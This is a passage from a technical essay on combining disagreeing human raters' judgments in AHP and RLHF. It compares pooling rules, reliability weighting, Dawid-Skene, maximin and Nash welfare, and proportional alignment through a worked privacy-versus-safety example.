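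The geometric result would stay the same, because doubling both of a rater's numbers does not change their ratio. This method assumes instead that people use ratios in the same way. If the dissenters tend to speak strongly, and their "nine times" means what the majority would call "three times", the geometric result for privacy should be 0.35 instead of 0.41. We cannot tell from the raters' answers which reading is right.

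Research on distortion in RLHF has its own convention, which is to assume that everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1. This assumption is also a decision about how much each person counts, and it can favour people who find one reply wonderful and the rest worthless over people who are moderately happy with several.

### A reward model for each rater

In machine learning, the equivalent of a rater's finished priorities is a reward model that predicts that rater's choices. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed an early version with mathematical guarantees. Fitting a whole reward model to one person's few answers would be hopeless, so they assume that all raters respond to the same underlying features of a reply, such as how cautious or how detailed it is. The developer learns these features from everyone's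 data. Each rater then has only a short list of numbers showing how much each feature matters to that person:

reward of a reply for rater *i* = sum over the features of (strength of the feature × its weight for rater *i*)

In the error bound, the error from the shared features shrinks as the total amount of data grows, but the error from a rater's personal weights shrinks only as that rater gives more answers. A new rater can use the features already learned from other people's data, so their answers are needed only to estimate their personal weights.

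For a system that needs one default reply, Park and colleagues combine the individual rewards. Their family of rules has a single setting, which runs from the lowest reward that anyone gives a reply, through the ordinary average, to the highest. Using the lowest is a maximin rule, one of the ways to guarantee minorities a floor. They prove that these rules correspond to rules for pooling probabilities. For example, suppose the chance that rater *i* picks a reply is proportional to e^(reward for *i*), which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two replies. Then e^(average reward) equals the geometric mean of the raters' chances of picking that reply, up to a factor that is the same for every reply. So a developer who averages the reward models is pooling the raters' choice probabilities geometrically, which gives extreme views a strong pull.

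Fitted rewards are hard to compare between people because the Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a reward gap from how reliably a person chooses. A rater who picks the safety reply three times in four gets a gap of 1.1, and one who picks it nine times in ten gets 2.2. The second might care twice as much, or might simply be more careful. Averaging the fitted rewards treats both cases the same, so it gives more influence to whoever chooses more consistently. Under Park and colleagues' rules, changing the scale of the rewards can change which reply wins, but adding the same constant to everyone's rewards cannot. They also discuss a rival proposal for which the reverse is true.

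Park and colleagues also show how a rater can gain by lying. Suppose every rater but one gives two answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, while the last gives 0.6 and 0.4. The group takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer, then rescales the two figures to sum to one. If everyone is honest, the result is 0.33 and 0.67. If the last rater reports 0.87 and 0.13 instead, the result is about 0.6 and 0.4, which matches that rater's true opinion. Park and colleagues propose charging raters for the harm their answers do to the others, which makes honesty the best strategy. This would be hard to introduce because developers normally pay raters.

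An option that takes fewer resources is to sort the raters into clusters and fit one model to each. With more clusters, each model fits its members better but has less data. Sorting by demographics is risky, because demographically similar people can have very different priorities. Von Solms asked 18 managers to compare five environmental risks. They all had degrees, worked for the same South African company and were between 30 and 50. He measured how far each manager's table of comparisons was from the group's with an index that equals 1 for identical tables and should not exceed 1.10. Seventeen of the 18 managers scored above 1.10, and the average was 1.61.

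Recent methods try to avoid fixed groups. Halpern and three co-authors showed in 2025 how to fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the raters' split on each pair of replies, without first clustering the raters, according to the survey by Halpern and colleagues. Other methods from 2025 and 2026 represent each user by a few weights on shared reward components, estimated from a handful of choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that alternate between guessing each rater's hidden type and training a separate policy for each type.

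Halpern and colleagues list several ways developers can use multiple models without averaging them, including showing the user several replies, writing a consensus statement, or choosing the model that best fits a user's stated preference. Another is to pick one of the models at random for each request, which amounts to linear pooling of their policies. On the panel, if each rater's model always gave the reply that rater prefers, the privacy reply would appear two times in nine. Both views would survive over many conversations, but each parent would get whichever one came up.

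### How many comparisons each person must make

Combining people's finished priorities requires several answers from each person, which developers rarely have. A full AHP table for eight criteria takes 28 comparisons, and linking all eight takes at least seven. Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Many preference datasets don't record who gave which answer at all.

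If each person gives one anonymous answer, an even split could mean that people are indifferent or that they form two opposed camps, and adding more people won't show which. Having the same people judge a second, similar comparison would reveal the difference, because nearly everyone would take the same side both times if there were two camps, but only about half would if they were choosing at random.

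Asking more people different questions is no substitute for working out each person's priorities. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that if two populations would split in the same way on every question, no finite set of anonymous answers can distinguish them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also proves that, without information about the annotators, the usual estimation methods cannot determine how much users differ in their preference for one reply over another.

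Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, work out what can be learned from one or two comparisons per person. In their model, each reply is described by a list of numbers and each rater by an equally long list of weights. A rater's utility for a reply is the sum of each number times its matching weight, and the rater always picks the reply with the higher utility. One comparison per person is enough to find the average of everyone's weights, and therefore the reply with the highest average utility, but not how widely utility varies among raters. If half the raters have one set of weights and half have the exact opposite, every comparison splits evenly, so a developer who wants to avoid divisive replies can't tell from the votes which ones they are.

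Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. Each rater's weights are a point on a sphere, and each comparison divides the sphere in half, giving a count of the raters on one side. Counts from every possible cut reveal the average rater and other features that differ between opposite sides of the sphere, but not features that are the same on both, such as the two camps. Finding those features requires knowing how often the same person falls on a given side of two different cuts.

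A single comparison also works if raters can say whether they strongly prefer one reply, for almost any definition of "strongly". This partly supports the AHP's practice of asking how much more important one item is than another, although a yes-or-no answer about strength gives far less information than a ratio. Halpern and colleagues cite another result that, under suitable conditions, asking people to choose the best of three replies achieves much the same thing.

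The result holds only if utility is a weighted sum of the features, a rater's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, and developers can produce a pair of replies that differ in any direction they choose. Every rater's weight vector must also have the same magnitude, which assumes that utility is comparable between people. Two comparisons reveal the mix of people in the population but not the views of any particular rater. That is enough for a rule that needs only the mix, such as one that subtracts a penalty for unequal utility from the average, but not for a chatbot to give a particular parent the reply that suits her.

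Aiyer and Shao reach a less hopeful result because they assume much less. In their model, people's choices are noisy, and one person's utilities can't be used to predict another's, or even the same person's on a different task. A developer who collects only one comparison per person therefore cannot reliably identify even the reply with the highest average utility. The example of a special reply that a fifth of users love, while every vote splits evenly, shows how this happens. The developer has to ask the same person to make the same comparison more than once.

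The number of repeats needed depends on the smallest gap in average utility between any two of the AI models being ranked. With the best methods, the maximum number of repeats per person grows with the logarithm of 1/gap, so halving the gap adds only a fixed number. With a simple average of each person's estimated utilities, halving the gap roughly quadruples the repeats needed. This method caps its estimates at the largest possible difference, so errors for people with the strongest preferences can only go downwards and don't cancel out across the population. One of the better methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average. However, the theory treats each repeat as an independent choice, and a person who sees the same two replies again will probably remember their first choice.

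### Comparisons on real groups

Theorists have long debated the two levels, but there is less evidence on how they compare in practice. In *Empirical properties of group preference aggregation methods employed in AHP*, Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri (2014) examined how accurately various methods at both levels recover the priorities they are meant to estimate. They identified five main classes of procedures that give identical or very similar expressions for those priorities, so many of the choices theorists disagree about may make little practical difference.

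Other comparisons depend heavily on what counts as success. *Application of Analytic Hierarchy Process to Prioritize Urban Transport Options* (Yedla and Shrestha, 2007) used several group methods to rank options for a cleaner and more energy-efficient transport system in Delhi. It tested the methods against conditions from social choice theory, and the most widely used one, the geometric mean method, did poorly. But this was one case, and a method can break a formal condition and still recommend a sensible plan.

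Szadoczki's *Distance based aggregation in group AHP* compared ways of combining finished priorities in 88,000 simulated cases. Methods that find the list closest to everyone's own did better than the traditional averages when there were at most six items. The measure of success was how well the group's ranking matched its members' rankings, which reveals little about how minority views fare. On the panel, any result that puts safety first would score the same, whether it gave privacy a priority of 0.41 or 0.01.

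Bernasconi and colleagues also found that systematic distortions in how people judge ratios affected group decisions more than random errors did in their experimental data. They propose correcting the judgments for these shared distortions, which remain whether one averages the judgments or the finished priorities.

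## The case for giving better raters more weight

Neither pooling nor priority-level aggregation specifies how much weight each rater should get. Equal weights are the usual choice, but they waste information if some raters judge better than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, describe five people who choose independently between two options, one of which is correct. Two of them are right 90% of the time and the other three 60%. If one of the two best decides alone, the group is right 90% of the time. A simple majority vote lowers this to 87.7%, but giving the two best three votes each and the others one vote each raises it to 92.7%. With these weights, the two best decide whenever they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they don't.

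The same reasoning applies to raters who check a chatbot's answers. If developers give a pharmacist's vote on a drug dose the same weight as everyone else's, they will sometimes train the chatbot to recommend the wrong dose.

Three common grounds for giving a rater more weight are expertise, consistency with the rater's own other answers, and agreement with other raters. A rater may meet one of these and not another. For example, a pharmacist may contradict herself at the end of a long shift, and nine raters can agree perfectly because they share a misconception.

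In a weighted geometric mean, each rater's exponent is their share of the total weight. With equal weights, the panel's ratio of privacy to safety is 0.69, which makes safety 1.44 times as important as privacy. Halving the weight of the two dissenters lowers the ratio to 0.50, which makes safety twice as important. If each dissenter instead has more than 1.75 times the weight of a majority rater, privacy ranks first. When raters only vote for a reply, that threshold rises to 3.5 times, because the strength of the dissenters' views no longer counts.

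### Who decides who is an expert

Forman and Peniwati report that Saaty suggested applying the analytic hierarchy process to the raters themselves. The analyst compares them on factors such as expertise, experience, previous performance, persuasive ability and effort, and the resulting priorities become their weights. Not all of these factors are evidence of good judgment. A persuasive rater may already have won over the others in discussion, and would then gain further influence from the extra weight.

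Someone also has to make these comparisons. Moreno-Jiménez, Salvador and colleagues (2014), in *Systemic decision making in AHP*, leave the weights to an outside analyst, whom they call a "supra decision maker". Ramanathan and Ganesh proposed in 1994 that the raters weight each other. Each rater divides one unit of weight among all members of the group. If the columns of a table M contain these proposals, the group's weights w are the ones that satisfy:

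w = Mw

A rater gets a high weight if raters with high weights think well of him. Suppose each of the seven majority raters gives 90% of his weight to the majority and 10% to the dissenters, while each of the two dissenters splits his evenly between the camps. The majority's total weight m must satisfy m = 0.9m + 0.5(1 − m), so m is 5/6. The dissenters' share falls from 22% to 17%, and the pooled ratio falls from 0.69 to 0.58. But if both dissenters gave all their weight to their own camp, the equation would be m = 0.9m. Its only solution is zero, so the two dissenters would determine the result alone.

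Forman and Peniwati object that the method uses the same weights for two tasks, which assumes that the people who are best at judging the question are also best at judging the raters. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, make a similar point about a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, which arrives at the same weights by having people average their opinions repeatedly. A person may be able to tell who is competent without being competent, or the reverse. Martini and Sprenger also warn that people attribute expertise to others based on reputation, age or gender, and cite studies that found a substantial gap between actual and perceived expertise.

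### Weights from a record of right answers

A record of past answers is better evidence of expertise than reputation. When there are two options, it also leads to an exact formula. Suppose that before anyone votes, each option is equally likely to be correct, and that raters make their mistakes independently. If a rater is right with probability p, that rater's vote for A multiplies the odds that A is correct by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides the odds by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The best rule therefore adds up the votes for each option, with each vote weighted by:

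ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, about 5.4 times the 0.41 given to a rater who is right 60% of the time. A rater who is right half the time has a weight of zero. On a factual question, two dissenters with 90% accuracy would outvote seven majority raters with 60% accuracy, by 4.4 to 2.8.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, showed that such a group's chance of error falls roughly exponentially as the sum of its raters' contributions rises. A rater who is right with probability p contributes (p − ½) × ln(p/(1 − p)). The 90% rater contributes 0.88 and the 60% rater 0.04, so it takes about 22 of the weaker raters to replace one of the stronger.

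The formula for weighting raters by accuracy relies heavily on raters making mistakes independently. Shapley and Grofman give an extreme example in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are usually right. If all three agree, they must be wrong. For ordinary cases, they suggest grouping voters who tend to make the same mistakes into blocs, working out how accurate each bloc is, and applying the formula to the blocs. Seven raters who learned the same thing from the same website might then count as little more than one.

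The analyst also has to estimate the accuracies. A rater who answers three test questions correctly has a measured accuracy of 100%, so the formula would give that rater infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich show that no rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. If the analyst starts by assuming that all accuracies are equally likely, however, the best rule treats this rater as 80% accurate.

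Roger Cooke's "classical model", a well-known method from 1991, scores experts on their estimates of quantities that the analyst knows, or will soon learn, but the experts do not. For each quantity, experts give three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below an expert's lowest value about once, above the highest about once, and between each neighboring pair about nine times. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate percentages would miss this pattern by at least as much by chance. If the truth lands five times in each of the four regions, the expert is badly overconfident, and the score is about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies calibration by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well with vague answers. Experts whose calibration is below a cutoff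 get no weight.

Approximate weights can still help. Martini and Sprenger review results for raters who estimate a number with independent errors centred on the truth. In that case, the best weights are inversely proportional to each rater's average squared error. If one rater typically misses by 1 and another by 2, the ideal weights are four to one, which give an average squared error of 0.80, compared with 1.25 for equal weights. Weights of two to one still reduce the error to 0.89, but giving the worse rater twice the weight by mistake raises it to 1.89.

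### Weights from consistency

An analyst without an answer key can still check whether a rater's answers fit together. Suppose a rater considers privacy three times as important as the parent's authority, authority three times as important as safety, and privacy and safety equally important. The first two answers imply that privacy is nine times as important as safety. Saaty's consistency ratio measures the size of the conflict:

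consistency ratio = ((λ − n) / (n − 1)) / random index

Here n is the number of items, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the rater's table, which equals n if the answers are perfectly consistent. The random index is the average value of the numerator for tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three items. For three items, λ is 1 + x + 1/x, where x³ is the answer given divided by the answer implied. Here x³ is 1/9, so λ is 3.56 and the consistency ratio is about 0.48, above Saaty's usual limit of 0.10. If the rater had considered privacy four times as important as safety, the ratio would have been 0.06.

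Analysts usually ask a rater who exceeds the limit to reconsider, but they can also turn the ratio into a weight, for example by taking its inverse. With the inverse, a rater with a ratio of 0.02 counts five times as much as one with 0.10. Moreno-Jiménez and colleagues instead turn each rater's answers into a probability distribution over possible priorities and combine the distributions with a weighted geometric mean. Conflicting answers produce a wider distribution, and wider distributions affect the result less.

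Consistency is a fairer test for dissenters than agreement because it doesn't compare them with anyone else. The dissenter who also compared the parent's authority with the other two aims was only slightly inconsistent, with a ratio below 0.01. But consistent raters aren't necessarily thoughtful, since someone who answers "equally important" to every question gets a perfect score. The test can also penalise strong views, because Saaty's scale stops at 9. A rater who considers privacy nine times as important as authority, and authority nine times as important as safety, would need to answer 81 when comparing privacy with safety. Answering 9 gives a ratio of 0.48, the same as for the rater who contradicted herself. And with only two items, as on the original panel, there is only one comparison, so consistency can't be checked.

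AI developers rarely have such tables, but they can check whether a rater gives the same answer twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a strong case for doing so before combining ratings. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, raters scored some prompts twice, in different words, and 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such answers often don't express a preference, in which case giving them less weight doesn't exclude anyone's view.

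However, weighting the PluriHarms raters by consistency would push harm ratings up, because the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters may have been paying closer attention to real dangers, but a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 also has little room to be inconsistent. Personal characteristics barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't have screened for it in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

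Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, propose a way to identify inconsistent raters without repeating questions. They show a language model ten of a rater's judgments about offensive comments and ask it to predict the rest. If it predicts them poorly, they count the rater as inconsistent and remove that rater's data. They aim to keep raters with unusual but coherent views, such as the few from one side of a war when most raters come from the other. But the model may predict a coherent view poorly because that view is rare in its training data. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably separate justified disagreement from inconsistency.

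### Weights from agreement

When there is no answer key, it is more common to estimate raters' accuracy from how well they agree with each other. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. They assume that every item has an unobserved true label and that, for each true label, a rater has a fixed probability of giving each possible label. A table of these probabilities, called a confusion matrix, describes the rater's habits, such as a tendency to call everything a tie.

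The calculation usually starts with the majority's labels as a first guess at the truth. It then estimates each rater's confusion matrix by comparing the rater's labels with the guesses, and uses the matrices to work out how likely each possible label is to be the true one. These two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Giving better raters more weight works well when there are facts to recover. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of twelve raters, two of whom were adversarial. With five raters per item, majority vote recovered 87.3% of the true labels, a vote that weighted each rater by reliability recovered 88.1%, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 94.4%. Much of that method's advantage came from the two adversarial raters. When the simulation replaced them with mediocre raters and used three raters per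 item, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7% and the other two methods each recovered 85.4%.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to chatbot training. They assume that "a latent true preference exists" for each pair of replies, but describe it as a statistical summary, not the only correct answer. They define a rater's reliability as the average chance that the rater gives the right label, then give more weight in training to pairs where reliable raters agree. In one test, this raised a small model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%, though a few other scores fell slightly. They used only ratings of helpfulness, and the benchmarks measure general quality, so the gains are little evidence of how well the method would work on questions of value.

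On such questions, their formula can make the panel look more united than it is. With a scaling coefficient of 1, a unanimous pair gets a training weight of 0.88, an evenly split pair 0.50, and a pair split seven to two 0.62. If the dissenters are rated half as reliable as the others, the seven-to-two pair's weight rises to 0.71. The developer then gives more weight in training to the reply the dissenters rejected, because of a reliability score that may itself reflect their dissent.

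A rater who consistently dissents can fare even worse. The log-odds rule gives a negative weight to anyone who is right less than half the time, which *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) describes as equivalent to reversing that person's vote. This makes sense if there is a fact to get right. A weather forecaster who is wrong 90% of the time is very useful to anyone who does the opposite of what he advises, and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) makes the same point about any expert who is consistently wrong about a yes-or-no question.

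Now suppose the nine raters judge many prompts on which privacy and safety conflict. The estimated "true" answers mostly follow the majority, so each of the seven majority raters matches them 90% of the time and gets a weight of 2.20, while each of the two dissenters matches them 10% of the time and gets a weight of −2.20. The rule therefore treats a dissenter's vote for the privacy reply as evidence for the safety reply, as strong as a majority rater's vote for it. As a result, a seven-to-two vote for the safety reply counts as stronger evidence for it (19.8) than a unanimous vote (11.0), because the dissenters' support would count against it.

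An analyst can't tell from the votes alone whether the dissenters or the majority are wrong. If the analyst swaps the two "true" labels and adjusts the confusion matrices to match, Dawid and Skene's model fits the votes equally well, but its estimated accuracy is now 90% for the dissenters and 10% for the majority. The calculation arrives at the solution that favors the majority because it starts from the majority's labels.

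*Towards Group Learning* (2022) describes a similar dependence when individual judges score experts. A judge's estimate of an expert's accuracy is the chance that the two agree:

(judge's accuracy × expert's accuracy) + (chance the judge is wrong × chance the expert is wrong)

A judge who is right only 40% of the time agrees with a 90% accurate expert 42% of the time, and so gives that expert a negative weight.

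MACE, which Dirk Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, is less harsh. It assumes that on each item a rater either gives the true label or "spams", which means choosing a label by personal habit, regardless of the truth. A rater's competence is the probability of not spamming. A rater with zero competence has no influence on the estimated answer, but a vote for a label never counts against that label. MACE would therefore ignore the dissenters on the panel rather than count their votes in favor of the majority's answer.

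In reward learning, the corresponding device is a rationality parameter for each rater. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual form, which adds a multiplier κ to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−κ(score of A − score of B))

If κ is large, the rater nearly always picks the reply with the higher score. If κ is zero, the rater picks at random, and if it is negative, the rater tends to pick the lower-scoring reply. When the two scores start out equal, a rater's choice moves them apart in proportion to κ, so κ works as a weight. The survey points out that one number per rater is crude, because someone may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others. A deeper problem is that the model uses the same scores for everyone, so it can account for a rater with different values only by treating that rater as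 less rational.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) estimate a rater's rationality from information about the rater, which can include age and gender. They interpret values of zero or below as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". If older raters cared more about privacy than the rest of the panel, this model could give less weight to older raters in general, including those who had not yet answered a question.

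Some methods weight individual comparisons rather than raters. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives full weight to every comparison that agrees with the model being trained and adjusts only those that contradict it. In its experiments, which reversed 10–30% of the labels, most of the adjustments were to reversed labels. But once a model has learned the majority's view, a sincere minority judgment contradicts the model just as a reversed label does.

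### What expertise in values could mean

All of these methods work best when the question has a correct answer. Shapley and Grofman suggest that where no choice is objectively correct, "correct" can mean what an infinitely large population would choose by majority vote. This is useful for predicting public opinion from a small panel, but it makes any minority opinion inaccurate by definition, however carefully considered.

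Some philosophers defend a stronger idea of expertise. Peter Singer argued in his 1972 essay "Moral Experts" that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, gathers the relevant facts and has time to think about them is more likely to reach a sound conclusion than someone who does none of this. The argument is persuasive even without a list of correct moral answers. A rater who hasn't considered whether the teenager might be in danger, or whether he would object if his own parents had read his messages, has made a worse judgment than one who has considered both.

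Another kind of expertise comes from living with the consequences. John Dewey wrote in 1927 that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. A rater whose parents read her messages when she was fifteen may remember that she stopped asking them for help, an effect other raters might not consider. If both dissenters had such experience, that would be a reason to weight them more heavily than the majority, perhaps even by more than the 1.75 times that would put privacy first.

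The most serious objection is that nobody can check who has this expertise without taking a side. Cooke's method needs questions with known answers. An analyst could use moral questions that almost everyone answers the same way, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. But nearly all raters would pass, so the results wouldn't show who is better at weighing privacy against safety. Harder questions would separate the raters, but the analyst would have to decide which answers are right, and would then give more weight to people who share the analyst's values.

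There is also evidence that training in ethics protects less against error than one might hope. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. This is a reason not to give a rater extra weight for a philosophy degree, but it doesn't refute Singer, since philosophers might still do better when they have time to investigate a real case.

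Weighting raters by experience is also difficult because affected people disagree. A parent whose child met an abuser online and the woman whose parents read her messages both know something that the other raters don't, but they may draw opposite conclusions. Each knows more about one kind of harm, but neither has special knowledge of how to compare the two. People with a stake in the outcome may also be biased. Martini and Sprenger point out that an environmentalist and an employee of a company that wants to develop a habitat will usually disagree about the likely damage, even if both are honest and have the same information.

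Even if some people know better, it doesn't follow that they should decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know what is best for a patient, but the patient can still refuse treatment. Martini and Sprenger likewise distinguish judging a method by how often it finds the truth from judging it by whether everyone can accept the result. Most democracies give people equal votes without assuming they are equally well informed.

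The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) allows a compromise between equal and unequal weights, because raters judge aims and replies separately. A developer could give child psychologists extra weight on whether a talk with the teenager would improve safety, and give all raters equal weight on how much safety matters compared with privacy. Standard chatbot training doesn't allow this, because a rater who picks one reply over another expresses both judgments in a single choice.

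## The case for guaranteeing minorities a floor or a share

Weighting raters by expertise or reliability can change who wins, but the losing side may still get nothing. That can be fair if the people who lose on one question win on others. If the panel's two dissenters were chosen at random for each question, each rater would be on the winning side 78% of the time. But if the same two people hold the minority view whenever privacy conflicts with safety, they lose all of those questions. They gain nothing by taking part, so they have no reason of their own to accept the results.

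The problem is worse for a chatbot than for a legislature. Voters can replace a government, and parties that oppose each other on one bill may need each other's votes on the next. A developer sets a default reply once, and the chatbot repeats it in many conversations. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that governments usually have safeguards against tyranny of the majority, such as a second legislative chamber. The paper proposes giving machine-learning developers explicit control over whose judgments form the majority.

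The guarantee can be a floor, which protects every group however small, or a share of the replies in proportion to the group's size.

### Four ways to divide the replies

Suppose the raters' priorities also measure how much they value each reply. A safety-first reply is worth 0.75 to each of the seven and 0.10 to each of the two. A privacy-first reply is worth 0.25 to each of the seven and 0.90 to each of the two. The chatbot can give one reply in some conversations and the other in the rest. If p is the share of safety-first replies, the average value to each rater is:

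each of the seven: 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.50p

each of the two: 0.10p + 0.90(1 − p) = 0.90 − 0.80p

| Rule | Share of safety-first replies (p) | Each of the seven receives | Each of the two receives | Total for all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 5.45 |
| Maximin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| Nash welfare | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 5.00 |
| Proportional shares | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 5.03 |

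The total for all nine raters is 3.55 + 1.90p, so it is highest when every reply puts safety first (p = 1). Maximin instead makes the worst-off rater as well off as possible. Raising p helps seven raters and hurts the other two, so maximin selects the point where both groups receive the same amount, p = 0.50.

Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of everyone's values (or their geometric mean, which gives the same ranking). A product is very sensitive to low values, so the rule avoids leaving anyone with almost nothing. Here it maximises (0.25 + 0.50p)⁷ × (0.90 − 0.80p)². Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives:

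3.5 / (0.25 + 0.50p) = 1.6 / (0.90 − 0.80p)

The solution is p = 0.76. Compared with maximizing the sum, maximizing Nash welfare nearly triples what each dissenter receives and reduces what each of the seven receives by 0.12. Maximin gives the dissenters much more, but it lowers the total by 17%, compared with 8% under Nash welfare.

*Welfarist Formulations for Diverse Similarity Search* (2026) applies Nash welfare to search results and lists several advantages of the rule. It treats everyone alike, ignores people who are indifferent between the options, favours transfers from the better off to the worse off, and gives the same result if all of one person's values double. It also adds variety only where the request allows it. In the paper's example, a search for "shirts" returns several colours, but a search for "blue shirt" returns blue ones.

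Nash welfare depends on what counts as zero. If we measure each rater's gain over the reply they like less, the seven gain 0.50p and the two gain 0.80(1 − p). The product is then highest at p = 7/9, the proportional share. With the original values, Nash welfare guarantees a small group very little. If the dissenters were less than one in thirteen of the population, it would put safety first every time. Proportional shares would still give them their fraction of the replies, and maximin would give them half.

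The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who didn't know their own place in society would apply maximin, choosing basic institutions that made the worst-off position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi replied that they should maximise the average. On the panel, someone with an equal chance of being any of the nine raters can expect 0.61 under the largest sum and 0.50 under maximin. But the dissenters already know which side they are on, so they can reasonably ask why they should be bound by a choice that assumes they don't.

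### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned maximin into a training method. The paper also proves a lower bound on how badly a single reward model serves a group with distinctive preferences. The bound rises as the group's share of the data falls.

Their method fits several reward models. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats these steps until the assignments stop changing. Then, at each step of training, it finds the group the chatbot serves worst, as judged by that group's reward model, and trains the chatbot to score higher on that model. The developer has to know which comparisons came from the same rater and choose the number of groups, but doesn't have to name them.

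Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with 60 training raters, all simulated by GPT-4, in two groups with conflicting tastes. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the larger group's choices 72% of the time and the smaller group's 42%, which is worse than guessing. A chatbot trained on such lopsided data beat the original model in 55% of comparisons by the larger group's standards and 45% by the smaller group's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 57.5% for the larger group and 60% for the smaller.

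However, MaxMin-RLHF was trained on equal numbers of raters from each group, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward model trained on equal numbers, which scored 56% and 52% for the two groups. Compared with that model, MaxMin-RLHF improved the second group's score by 8 percentage points, measured on only 50 prompts. Real raters are also unlikely to divide so neatly into two groups.

The guarantee covers the reward models' scores, and Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 0.20 to every score in the dissenters' reward model would change none of its predictions, but it would make the dissenters look better off. On the panel, maximin would then raise the share of safety-first replies from 0.50 to 0.65. A developer therefore has to decide how to line up the groups' scores before identifying the worst-off group. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a less compute-intensive alternative,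 adds that training several reward models takes a lot of compute and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, build on direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model without a reward model, making the replies raters chose more likely and the ones they rejected less likely. Each group has a weight that grows when the model fits that group's choices badly, and groups with larger weights have more effect on the next adjustment.

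This method needs a group label on every comparison, so the developer must name the groups in advance. Because it also adds the label to the prompt, the finished chatbot needs each user's group as input. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of models, the worst group's error approaches the lowest achievable level as training continues.

They tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It reduced the error for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served. But they treated each country's most popular answer as the correct one, so the method did not protect an Egyptian who disagreed with most Egyptians. They also concede that focusing on the worst case can lower average performance, and offer a setting that balances the two.

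Developers can apply the same idea when they collect data. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats the quality of the training data for each persona (a type of user) as that persona's welfare, and divides a budget for human feedback accordingly. The paper guarantees that this division is the best according to its own estimates, but the guarantee doesn't cover how the trained chatbot will treat anyone.

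### Matching the population's shares

Kim and colleagues showed that RLHF and NLHF can lead a model to always choose one reply, even when it has only slightly more support than another. They propose that the model instead give each reply in proportion to its support. Their method, population-proportional alignment, defines a group as everyone with the same first choice, and it needs only anonymous comparisons, without group labels.

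Comparisons limit how many raters can have a given reply as their first choice, though they don't reveal each rater's first choice. If only four raters in nine prefer reading the messages to talking with the teenager, at most four can have reading as their first choice. A reply's lowest share of the vote against any rival is therefore an upper bound on the share of raters who like it best. The chatbot gives each reply in proportion to that bound.

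With two replies, the result is exactly proportional, so the panel gets 78% safety-first and 22% privacy-first. With three, it may not be. Suppose four of nine raters rank reading first, talking second and refusing last, four have the reverse order, and the ninth ranks talking first, reading second and refusing last. Based on the comparisons alone, the upper bounds on the share of raters who put each reply first are 4/9 for reading, 4/9 for refusing and 5/9 for talking. Dividing each bound by their total, 13/9, means the chatbot suggests talking 38% of the time and gives each of the other replies 31% of the time. Talking gets far more than a one-ninth share, even though only one rater put it first, because the comparisons allow for it to have been the first choice of five.

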